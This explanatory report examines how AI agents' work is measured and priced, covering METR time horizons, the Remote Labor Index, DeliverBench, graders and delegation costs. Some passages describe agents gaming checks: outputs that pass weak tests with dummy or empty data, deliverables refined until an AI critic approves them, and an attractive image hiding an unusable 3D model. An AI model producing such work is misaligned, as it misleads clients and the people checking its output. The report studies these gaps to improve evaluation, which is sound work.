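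Equal jumps on METR's scale may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

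METR cautions against applying its horizons to whole jobs. Most jobs involve other people and results that a script can't score. In follow-up work, agents' scores dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole. The November update also included tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new test of AI models for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

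For these reasons, METR's figure only weakly supports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 can write financial reports "that could take a week of effort". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that even within AI research, agents do much worse on the tasks its employees actually give them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives a success rate of 46% for research tasks of two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most for that work. Results also varied widely by kind of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

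*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google found on their internal work with extrapolations from METR's chart. Faisal gives the internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the extrapolations infer a METR horizon from a model's general benchmark scores. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, a firm that needs four successes in five when it delegates its own work would be wise to start from a horizon closer to minutes than to days.

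### When longer projects aren't harder

Time-horizon analysis relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety tested this assumption on the Remote Labor Index. It grouped the projects by the hours that the freelancers had reported and calculated the success rates of three models in each group. The rates were flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

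Fitting a logistic curve to results like these gives a meaningless time horizon. For example, if an agent succeeded on 14% of four-hour projects and 17% of 32-hour projects, the curve would reach 50% only at more than 50 million hours of human work. It would also predict that the agent succeeds more often above that length than below it, which is the opposite of what a time horizon is supposed to mean. The Center for AI Safety therefore still reports the automation rate instead.

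It gives examples that help explain the pattern. Transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a skilled person but is still out of reach for AI, while current models finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. A collection with both kinds of work can hide the effect of length. Suppose an agent's results look like this:

| | Short projects | Long projects |
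|---|---|---|
| Music transcription | 8 successes in 80 (10%) | 1 success in 20 (5%) |
| Digital illustration | 8 successes in 20 (40%) | 16 successes in 80 (20%) |
| All projects | 16 in 100 (16%) | 17 in 100 (17%) |

Within each kind of work, this agent is half as likely to succeed on long projects as on short ones. Its overall success rate is still slightly higher on long projects, because most of them are illustrations, which it does better than other kinds of work.

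It's unclear whether something like this happened in the Remote Labor Index. The July results also contain few successes, with the best model, Claude Fable 5, completing 38 projects. If the projects were split into four groups of 60, each with about the average success rate, the 95% margin of error for each group would be around nine percentage points, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed. Fable 5.2's 99 successes in November would allow a sharper test, especially if the Center for AI Safety compared long and short projects within each category.

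Office work may lie somewhere between METR's software tasks and the freelance projects. In GDPval, AI deliverables compared less well with professionals' work as tasks got longer. But tasks of different lengths are often also different kinds of work, so a trend with length can mislead. In the investment firm's sample, every short job was a spreadsheet and every long one was a memo. The success rates of 90% at two hours, 50% at eight and 10% at 40 fit a curve with an eight-hour horizon very well, but the firm can't tell whether the agent struggled with length or with memos.

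To find out, the firm could give the agent a two-page memo that takes an analyst two hours and a spreadsheet rebuild that takes 40 hours. If the agent fails the memo and completes the rebuild, the eight-hour horizon doesn't help the firm decide what to delegate. A separate curve for each kind of work would be more informative, but each curve would need enough tasks at several lengths.

### How errors build up

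Long jobs should be harder because each step, like each requirement in a rubric, is another chance to fail. If a project has 15 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. The same agent would get through six steps 74% of the time and 21 steps 34% of the time. To have a 90% chance of completing the 15-step project, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.3% of the time.

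GPT-5's results don't fit this model well. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of human work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 9% chance of success at eight hours. METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 was only 25 minutes, and its fitted curve gives 26% at eight hours. The agent did worse than the simple model predicts on fairly short tasks and better on long ones. We would expect this pattern if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, as METR's thirds suggest.

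Multiplying the success rates also assumes that mistakes are never fixed. A person who finds a wrong total on Thursday goes back and fixes Tuesday's spreadsheet, and an agent that can do this needn't get every step right the first time. If it fixes half of its errors before the handover, the effective failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of a correct 15-step project rises to 0.975¹⁵, about 68%. If it fixes four-fifths of them, the chance is 86%.

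Liu and colleagues' DeliverBench includes a real example of this kind of repair. In a forensic accounting project that traces a company's money through its suppliers, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on the second subtask because it never submitted a required workbook. Multiplying success rates across subtasks would have counted the whole project as a failure at that point. But during the third subtask, Claude found that the file was missing and rebuilt it with 3,327 rows of transactions for use in later analysis. Its final package scored 84, the highest of any system on that project and Claude's own best result on any project.

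A step that was correct on Monday can become wrong on Wednesday when the client sends a new figure. The agent then has to work out which of its finished files depend on the old figure. Tests that give the agent a single brief and collect one deliverable can't measure how well it does this.

### Eleven projects that change along the way

DeliverBench can measure it because each project is assigned in stages. Liu and colleagues worked with 13 professionals to divide the 11 projects into 150 subtasks, with 6 to 21 per project. The projects require 111 final files in total. Four projects are in finance, two are in medicine, and there is one each in law, audit, strategy, design and data operations.

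Only 36% of the 661 input files are available at the start. The rest arrive in 2 to 15 later batches per project, along with feedback from simulated clients and reviewers who respond to what the agent submitted. The agent keeps its files and session from one subtask to the next, and nobody replaces a bad file with a correct one. A wrong debt figure in an early report can therefore end up in the financial model and the closing documents.

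In one project, the agent has to help refinance a digital infrastructure company. Over 13 subtasks, it examines earnings, permits, equipment and tax, turns the findings into a presentation and proposed loan terms, and builds a financial model from those terms. It then answers lenders' questions, which depend on the documents it sent them, and prepares a package of six files for the signing. If a permit is still missing, the agent has to mention this in every relevant document, from the first reports to the final package.

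All seven systems found this project difficult. Even the best final package, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored only 42 out of 100.

Liu and colleagues score each subtask when the agent submits it, using only the information available at that point. At the end they score the whole package on the quality of each file, on whether the files agree with one another, and on whether the client could accept the package and act on it. An AI model does the grading, and it matched experts on 93% of the decisions in a partial check. The following table gives the average scores and the number of final packages that scored at least 75:

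| Model | Intermediate work | Final delivery | Difference | Packages at 75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 14.8 | 4 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 | 13.0 | 4 of 11 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 | 12.8 | 1 of 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 11.3 | 1 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 | 15.8 | None |
| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 18.5 | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 | 17.7 | None |

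Claude Opus 5 scored at least 90 on half of the 150 subtasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 36%, while no other model did so on more than 27%. Claude had a small lead in the final scores but ran much longer, averaging 10.5 hours per project compared with about two hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Final scores were lower than intermediate scores in 69 of the 77 combinations of system and project. Claude averaged 88 on the subtasks of the financial due diligence project but scored 55 on the final package. A partner who approved each piece as it arrived might not have noticed a problem until the final package.

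The final score reuses only 1,150 of the 3,828 subtask criteria and adds 485 new ones about agreement between files and acceptance of the package. Some of the drop may therefore come from harder criteria, so it doesn't show that the work lost a sixth or a third of its quality along the way. Liu and colleagues could measure the decline directly by comparing results on the 1,150 criteria that appear in both scores.

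The final packages averaged 76 for completeness but only 59 for correctness and 54 for usability. They contained most of what the client had asked for, but the client would have had trouble using it.

### Corrections that don't reach every file

Agents often recorded a correction without acting on all its consequences. In the due diligence, for example, GLM 5.2 did not correct the payment schedule. Two more examples come from stronger or newer systems, which one might expect to avoid such mistakes.

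While GPT-5.6 Sol was working on an audit of a company's computer controls, a reviewer pointed out that nobody had verified whether the sample came from a complete set of records. The agent added this limitation to its summary and list of issues, and wrote in both that the audit couldn't reach a conclusion about the control. But the detailed workpaper for the same control still described the sample as complete and properly random. An auditor who relied on the workpaper could have trusted a control that nobody had properly tested.

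In the interior-design project, a client decided to replace a dressing table with a chest of drawers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded the new requirement, but its final register of decisions still listed keeping the dressing table as the current plan, along with the follow-up work. The client might notice this mistake at a meeting, but a contractor working from the register would probably not notice until the wrong furniture was in the room.

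The audit project allows a rough comparison of these two abilities across all seven systems. Every system met the four criteria for responding to the review comments. Only four passed the check for carrying the changes into the other affected files, and only one passed the check that a reader could trace the changes from file to file. The exact proportions don't mean much because this is one project with a handful of criteria, but the results suggest that asking an agent whether it has dealt with the feedback is a poor way to find out.

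DeliverBench has 11 projects and reports one outcome for each system on each project, which is too little to estimate how reliably an agent would deliver a particular kind of project. People also forget to update appendices, but the benchmark gives no scores for human professionals working under the same rules, so it can't show whether agents make such mistakes more often. The seven systems tested didn't include newer models such as Fable 5.2, which may do better.

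A firm can test the same ability on its own work without building a whole benchmark. In a due-diligence project, for example, the tester first lists every place that a loan's repayment date affects, which might be the debt schedule, the cash-flow forecast, the memo, the slides and the list of open questions. Halfway through the project, the tester sends the agent a corrected date. The agent can revise any of its files before the handover, as an analyst could. The correction counts as complete only if all five places agree with the new date.

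## Grading finished work with people, rubrics and AI

In the repayment-date test, a tester can check mechanically whether all five places show the new date. Deciding whether the memo is good enough to use is harder. An expert can judge it as a whole, or a grader can score it against a rubric, which is a written list of requirements. If the deliverable is software, a program can run tests on it. An *automated grader* is an AI model that judges deliverables in place of a person. It can give either an overall verdict or a rubric score.

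| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's overall judgement | Work that meets the brief on paper but looks amateurish or would be awkward to use | Errors deep in the files, if time is short | Expert hours for every deliverable |
| Rubric | Faults that its writer anticipated | Faults that its writer didn't think of | Writing a new one for each task, then scoring |
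| Software tests | Code that doesn't run or gives the wrong output | Wrong content that no test compares with the source, and code that is hard to maintain | Writing the tests; rerunning them is almost free |
| Automated grader | Missing files and other visible faults | Faults that appear only in software it operates badly | Little per deliverable, plus human grading to check it |

### What people and rubrics catch

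An overall judgement suits work whose quality is hard to define in advance, such as the designs in the Remote Labor Index, but it takes a lot of human time. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model, at over an hour each, take roughly one person's working year. Grading the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects takes only about 137 hours, even with three graders on each, because Mazeika and colleagues asked for much quicker judgements, which risk missing errors deep in the files.

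A rubric directs graders to specific requirements and records why a deliverable failed. But its writer can easily miss something. Hua and colleagues examined the public 54-point rubric for GDPval's task on assessing the risk of federal grants. The brief requires a tool that works for every type of applicant, but the rubric has no item for this. The rubric also requires a yes-or-no question on every topic, although the brief makes an exception for conflicts of interest. A tool that followed the brief exactly could therefore lose points. This doesn't affect GDPval's main scores, which come from expert comparisons, but it would affect anyone who graded with the rubric alone.

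Rubrics work better when they include items about the deliverable as a whole. In DeliverBench's forensic accounting project, Claude Opus 5's final files scored 88.8 for individual quality and 100 for agreement with one another, but only 60 on the criteria for accepting them as a package. Liu and colleagues found that the package didn't explain clearly enough what still needed authorisation, what evidence would settle the open questions, or in what order to review and issue the report, so a client could have been left not knowing what to do next.

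### Software tests that let wrong data through

A software test runs a program and compares the result with what the test's author expected. It gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to repeat, so coding benchmarks rely heavily on tests. However, a test may check only part of the result.

In one task from the software engineering benchmark APEX-SWE, an agent must write a script that uploads a list of users to cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a non-empty file in the right format and place, but none compares the file with the original list. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts to demonstrate the problem. One uploaded five dummy users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. One extra test, which compared the uploaded rows with the list, rejected the faulty scripts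 and still passed the correct one.

Hua and colleagues then audited the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. The tests checked everything that had to come from a source in 12 tasks, some of it in 10, and none of it in 3. An agent could therefore alter established content in 13 of the 25 tasks and still pass. Two authors classified the tasks independently, agreed on 21, and settled the other 4 using written definitions.

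The researchers based this finding on reading the test code for most tasks, but they confirmed it for two by running faulty scripts. In the second, an agent is supposed to archive records from a ticketing system. A faulty script passed all 14 tests without ever contacting the system. It uploaded a table with headings but no rows and reported zero archived tickets.

The gaps were concentrated in outputs with many records. Of the 13 weak tasks, 11 produced collections of records, while ten of the 12 fully checked tasks produced a single record or value, presumably because one value is easier to compare than a whole table. Grading spreadsheets with tests could have the same problem, since most of a spreadsheet's value may be in hundreds of rows that no test checks.

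The audit doesn't show how often agents submitted altered data. A capable agent has little reason to scramble email addresses, so APEX-SWE's published scores may still be roughly right. The gap matters more when an agent can't reach the real data, because it can submit an empty archive and get the same mark as for a complete one.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

Even thorough tests may not match the standard of the people who maintain the code. In open-source software, a contributor submits a change as a *pull request* (PR), and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main code.

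For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but when METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests, none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks had taken people.

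A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four real maintainers decide whether to accept 296 pull requests by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. The pull requests were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

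Without this baseline, METR would have blamed the agents for rejections caused by strict or inconsistent reviewing. It divided each acceptance rate by the baseline of 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the test scores, instead of 35, and roughly half of the AI work that passed the tests was still not good enough to merge. Maintainers rejected some work for poor style or ignoring a project's conventions, but some for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem.

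Maintainers also reviewed 31 pull requests that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that failing the tests is much stronger evidence of bad work than passing them is of good work.

Changing the grader also changes a model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes using the tests and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. The problems cover a narrow range of lengths, so neither figure is precise, but the large difference between them is the most reliable part of the analysis.

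Both studies used models more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The agents also had one attempt and no review comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults in code quality. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since it was 18 points for one project and 43 for another, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing and may simply have been strict.

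### An automated grader that overrated newer models

Automated graders could in principle approximate human judgement at a cost closer to that of software tests. The Center for AI Safety built an agent to do this for the Remote Labor Index. The agent opened the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected both and decided whether a client would accept the AI's.

The Center for AI Safety calibrated the judge on the work of four older models. It set a single threshold so that the judge accepted about 3% of their deliverables, close to the 3.3% that people had accepted. It then used the same threshold on two newer models:

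| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

Most of the judge's acceptances were wrong for both models. Based on project counts calculated from the percentages, at least 28 of its 43 acceptances for GPT-5.5 were wrong, as were at least 25 of its 45 for Opus 4.8. These minimums assume that the judge accepted every project that people accepted.

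The judge was much better at ranking models. Its ranking had a *Spearman correlation* of 0.90 with the human ranking, on a scale from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. For *n* models with no ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of two neighbours, those two models each move by one rank, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90.

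Because the formula uses only ranks, a judge could triple every model's score and still have a perfect correlation of 1. The Center for AI Safety's judge could therefore help a developer check whether a new model is better than the last one, but a client couldn't use it to decide how many projects to hand over. Dividing its scores by a fixed number wouldn't correct them, since it overestimated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by 2.3.

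The bathroom project mentioned earlier helps explain what went wrong. The client supplied a scanned property plan, photos and measurements, and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. The client could have approved the picture and then discovered there was no usable design behind it.

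A grader has to open the 3D file and inspect its geometry to catch the fake. The Center for AI Safety argues that operating professional software is still one of the things agents do worst, so an AI judge has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades.

The calibration probably made matters worse. Older models often failed obviously, for example by submitting empty files, so a judge could get the right total by rejecting whatever looked broken. The newer agents had revised their deliverables until an AI critic accepted them. This would tend to remove the faults an AI reviewer can detect and leave the ones it can't, so a second AI reviewer would probably miss them too.

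### How high agreement can hide a wrong score

OpenAI tested its automated grader for GDPval by measuring how often it agreed with experts. *GDPval* reports average agreement of 65.7% between the grader and experts and 70.8% between two experts, with ties counted the same way in both comparisons.

The grader seems almost as good as a second expert, but its agreement rate doesn't show whether its errors cancel out. Suppose an expert judges that an AI wins 40 of 100 comparisons with a professional, and the grader reverses 34 of those 100 verdicts. The AI still appears to win 40 if half of the reversals favour it and half favour the professional, but it appears to win 74 if all of them favour it.

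Agreement is also easier to reach when most of the AI work is poor, as with the Remote Labor Index in 2025. In GDPval, experts preferred the professional's version to GPT-4o's about 87% of the time, so a grader that always chose the professional would have had at least 87% agreement without examining the work. For GPT-5, the same rule would give only a little over 61%. Agreement was in fact highest for the weaker models, so a high rate on older models is poor evidence that a grader can judge newer ones.

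OpenAI's grader was based on GPT-5. *GDPval* links the grader's weaker agreement on OpenAI's more capable models to earlier evidence that AI models often favour their own responses. OpenAI also marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable, including some that needed internet access or a programming language other than Python.

DeliverBench's automated grader matched experts on 446 of 478 rubric decisions, or 93%. Agreement was higher than on GDPval, probably in part because answering a yes-or-no question about one requirement is easier than choosing between two whole deliverables. Liu and colleagues checked only the work of one system, GPT-5.6 Sol, on three of the 11 projects. The grader was a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and its accuracy may differ on work by Claude or Qwen, which they did not check.

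A grader can get nearly every rubric item right and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose a partner at the investment firm grades ten memos on a 20-item rubric, and an automated grader agrees with her on 190 of the 200 decisions. If its ten mistakes are all failures to catch a wrong debt figure, one in each memo, it has approved ten unusable memos despite 95% agreement.

DeliverBench has this problem because certain serious failures set a project's final score to zero. The 93% figure weights all 478 decisions equally, so if the grader missed one of these failures, it would count as a single error, even though it could turn a score of zero into a high one.

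The rubric may also omit the most important requirement. If the rubric for the bathroom project had no item on whether the image came from the 3D model, a person and an automated grader could agree on every item and both miss that the image was fake.

### A grading procedure

An organisation that has chosen its tasks and written its requirements could grade the results as follows:

1. Blind the deliverables, as in the earlier procedure, and mix in some human work that the organisation has already accepted. The share of this work that graders reject shows how strict they are. If there are several versions of the same task, put them in separate rounds. METR did this and found no sign that repeated exposure made maintainers harsher or more lenient.

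2. Run any software tests before people start grading. Reject work that fails, after checking a few failures by hand, and treat a pass only as a reason to look further.

3. Have two people grade each deliverable independently. Each should score the rubric and also answer one overall question, such as "Would you use this as it is?" A rubric average can hide unusable work, as it did when Hong and colleagues tested AI on Epoch AI's own tasks.

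4. Decide beforehand what happens when the graders disagree. Suppose both accept 16 of 40 memos, both reject 16, and they split on the other eight. The acceptance rate is 40% if a split counts as a rejection and 60% if it counts as an acceptance. A third grader, who doesn't know about the dispute, can settle each split by majority, which is the rule that Scale Labs uses for the Remote Labor Index. If a bad memo could be very expensive, counting splits as rejections is safer. Either way, report how many there were.

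5. Use an automated grader for absolute scores only after checking it on each new model's work. People should grade a random sample of the deliverables it accepted and another of those it rejected, without seeing its verdicts. Where possible, choose a grader from a different developer than the model's.

6. Publish an interval around the final score, and base it on the number of tasks. Two opinions of one memo don't provide as much information as opinions of two memos.

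This example combines the last two steps. Suppose a new model writes 200 company profiles, and an automated grader accepts 80 of them, or 40%. People grade 30 of the accepted profiles and accept 15, then grade 30 of the rejected ones and accept three. The corrected acceptance rate is (80 × 0.5 + 120 × 0.1) / 200, or 26%. With samples this small, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 16% and 36%, below the automated grader's 40%.

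If the firm had instead ignored the automated grader and had people grade 60 randomly chosen profiles, the margin would have been about 11 points, so the automated grader's 200 verdicts made almost no difference in this example. If people had agreed with the automated grader on 28 of the 30 profiles in each group, its verdicts would have cut the margin from about 12 points to about six. The value of an automated grader therefore depends on how well it judges the newest model's work, which the firm can learn only by having people grade some of that work.

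## Counting the cost of checking and redoing work

A firm that has graded an agent's work knows how often the work is acceptable, but not whether delegating it saves money. People have to check every deliverable and redo the unacceptable ones, and their time often costs far more than the agent does.

### When delegation pays

Suppose a person would charge *H* for a job. A client who gives it to an agent pays *A* for the agent, *B* for any briefing that a person wouldn't have needed, and *R* for review. The client accepts the deliverable with probability *p*. Otherwise, a person does the whole job from scratch for *H*. The expected cost is:

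A + B + R + (1 − p)H

Delegation pays when this is less than *H*, which simplifies to:

A + B + R < pH

The left side is what the client spends on every attempt, and the right side is what an attempt saves on average. Dividing the left side by *H* gives the acceptance rate at which the client breaks even.

The Remote Labor Index supplies most of the numbers for an example. Its 240 projects cost $143,991 in total, according to Scale Labs, so *H* is about $600. (Mazeika and colleagues report an average of $633, which would make little difference.) We set *A* at $150, the Center for AI Safety's spending cap for Claude Fable 5. The briefs already existed, so *B* is zero. We assume that review costs $75. The break-even rate is then (150 + 75) / 600, or 37.5%.

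| Average per project | At 15.8% accepted (Fable 5) | At 41.3% accepted (Fable 5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and review | $225 | $225 |
| Redoing rejected work | $505 | $352 |
| Total | $730 | $577 |
| Compared with $600 | $130 more | $23 less |

A client who tried the agent first would lose money at Fable 5's acceptance rate and save about 4% at Fable 5.2's. That saving is small given that Fable 5.2 completes more than twice as many projects as Fable 5. It is also uncertain, because the 95% range for Fable 5.2's acceptance rate, about 35% to 47%, includes the break-even point.

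With the same prices and a 41.3% success rate, autoflation would show a 31% saving because it leaves out the costs of review and failed attempts.

The agent's cost is uncertain too. The $150 is a spending cap, not an average, and Anthropic hasn't stated the budget for Fable 5.2. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model cost an average of $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Those tasks are probably smaller than a typical freelance project. But if a project cost that little, the break-even rate would fall to 17%, and Fable 5.2 would save $146 per project. Fable 5's rate of 15.8% would still be just below break-even.

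The price of the project matters at least as much. The median project in the index cost $200, less than the assumed $225 for the agent and review, so delegating it would lose money even with a perfect agent. Small projects presumably cost less to run and review, but at $225 per project and a 41.3% acceptance rate, delegation saves money only on projects priced above about $545.

When prices vary this much, the client should weight the acceptance rate by price. Manus, the best of the first six agents tested on the index, completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects made up only 1.2% of the total value. If Fable 5.2's successes were also worth about half the average, its weighted rate would be roughly 20%, and the client would lose more than $100 per project. Anthropic published only the share of projects accepted, not their share of the total value, so the $23 saving depends on the accepted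 projects being worth about as much as the rejected ones.

### Repairs and missed faults

People can sometimes repair a rejected deliverable instead of starting again. If the average repair costs *F*, the expected cost of delegating becomes A + B + R + (1 − p)F. If repairs cost half as much as redoing the work, or $300 per project, delegating to Fable 5 would cost $478 on average instead of $730, and delegating to Fable 5.2 would cost $401. Both would save money, even though Fable 5 fails on five projects out of six. Fable 5 would break even if repairs cost about 74% as much as redoing the work.

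It is therefore worth recording in any test how much of a failed deliverable a person can reuse. METR estimated that fixing four AI-written code changes that had passed their tests would take about a third of the time people had taken to do the whole tasks. Anson Ho, by contrast, would rather have rewritten Claude's article than repaired it. A reviewer can always abandon a bad draft, so *F* shouldn't exceed *H* by much, but people often spend an hour on a draft before discovering that it is beyond repair.

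Reviewers also miss things. Let *m* be the share of accepted deliverables that contain a serious fault the reviewer didn't notice, and *L* the average loss from such a fault. Delegation now pays when:

A + B + R + (1 − p)F + pmL < H

People make mistakes as well, so strictly *m* should count only the faults beyond those a human's version would have contained.

In the Fable 5.2 example with full redoing, even a small *m* would wipe out the $23 saving. If a missed fault costs $5,000, a missed fault in one in 90 accepted deliverables is enough. An ordinary error, such as a wrong measurement on a floor plan, could cost that much if a builder relies on it.

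A client can reduce *m* by spending more on *R*. The assumed $75 would buy about 95 minutes of review at the average rate in *GDPval*'s cost estimates. The index's graders spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable and had the professional's version to compare it with. A client who reviewed at that pace would pay only about $9, and the break-even rate would fall from 37.5% to about 27%. But the client would have no professional version for comparison and would probably catch fewer of the faults that matter.

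Review time also differs between good and bad work. An empty file takes seconds to reject, but GPT-5.5's faked picture of a bathroom takes longer. As agents improve, *p* rises, but the remaining failures may take longer to find.

### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times faster

OpenAI made a similar calculation for GDPval's 220 public tasks. The average task takes an expert 404 minutes and costs $361 at the occupation's median wage. Reviewing an AI deliverable takes 109 minutes on average and costs $86. The experts reported their own task times, which other experts checked. OpenAI measured review times by how long graders spent on each task the first time they saw it.

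The estimates treat the share of comparisons that the model won against the professional as the acceptance rate. If the expert rejects the model's work, the expert does the whole task by hand, or tries the model again until it succeeds. The table shows how many times faster or cheaper each method is than working without AI:

| Model | Win rate | Speed, model alone | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries |
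|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than the expert and 474 times cheaper. When the expert tried GPT-5 once, reviewed its output and redid the work when necessary, the speed advantage shrank to 1.12 times, saving about 11% of the expert's time. GPT-4o was the fastest model on its own, but an expert who tried it first would have finished later than one who worked without it.

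GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and the expert's review took 109. Redoing the 61% of tasks that needed it added 246 minutes, averaged across all tasks. The total was about 360 minutes per task, compared with 404 for the expert working without the model. A model that answered instantly would have saved only another 4.5 minutes. Even if it also won every comparison, the expert would still have to review the work, so the speed gain could never exceed 404/109, or about 3.7 times.

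Repeated tries look much better for GPT-5, but the figures assume that every attempt at every task has the same 39% chance of success. If GPT-5 instead always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed on the rest, the first try would still bring the average down to 360 minutes, but a second would only add another round of review on the failures. The average would then rise to about 429 minutes, which is worse than not using AI. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time and had mixed results on others. An expert who has seen one hopeless attempt should usually not ask for another.

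*GDPval* argues that its estimates penalise the model too heavily, because a professional would adjust the instructions after a failure and would review later versions faster. This is plausible, but helping the model also takes time. If an expert spends 30 minutes writing comments, the next attempt takes about 144 minutes including review, and is worth making only if it has at least a 36% chance of success. A firm should count those minutes as part of the cost, even when the comments don't fix the work, as with Claude's article for Ho.

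The speedup again depends heavily on the acceptance standard. By the rough count given earlier, about four in five of GPT-5's deliverables were good enough to use. With *p* at 80%, one try would make the expert about twice as fast. GPT-5.5's later win-or-tie rate of 84.9% would give about 2.3 times, if its deliverables took as long to produce and review as GPT-5's. Both gains are substantial but far below 90 times.

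OpenAI's calculation makes AI look worse than it should by leaving out the review that a human's work would normally get, but better than it should by leaving out catastrophic mistakes. Nearly 2% of GPT-5's deliverables were catastrophic by the earlier estimate. If review caught nine in ten of these, about one deliverable in 550 would still cause serious harm. If each cost $100,000, the expected loss would be about $180 per task, half of what the expert charges for the task.

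The freelance market offers some indirect evidence about how much human work is still needed when AI is used. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients may be paying people to direct and correct AI, or they may be commissioning more ambitious projects. The budgets don't show whether an agent with an expert's help costs less than the expert alone. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since Upwork earns money from freelance hiring and OpenAI sells AI models.

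### When somebody else does the checking

In all these calculations, whoever decides to use the agent also pays for the review, but at work someone else often pays. Suppose an analyst who earns $50 an hour saves six hours by sending out an agent's company profile without reading it. Four colleagues on the same pay then each spend two hours working out what is wrong with it. The analyst has saved $300 worth of time, but the firm has spent $400 on the colleagues' time.

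*Workslop* is AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online. Forty percent said they had received workslop in the previous month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that respondents estimated it made up 15.4% of the work they received, and 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time. Respondents reported losing an average of 1 hour 56 minutes per incident.

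According to The Decoder, 40% of the unchecked AI work came from coworkers, 18% went from staff to managers, and 16% went from managers to staff. When junior staff send unchecked work to their managers, the firm moves the checking to people whose time costs more.

BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month and calculates that a company with 10,000 employees loses about $9 million a year. BetterUp describes the $186 differently on different pages. *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* calls it a monthly cost per employee, which would come to over $22 million a year for such a company. The $9 million figure follows only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who receive workslop, which makes the average across all employees about $74 a month.

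A more serious problem is that the $9 million estimate includes time people would have spent dealing with colleagues' bad work even without AI. Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told AB magazine that the nearly two hours per incident is only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. If the cost falls in proportion to the time, the part due to AI is closer to $1.5 million.

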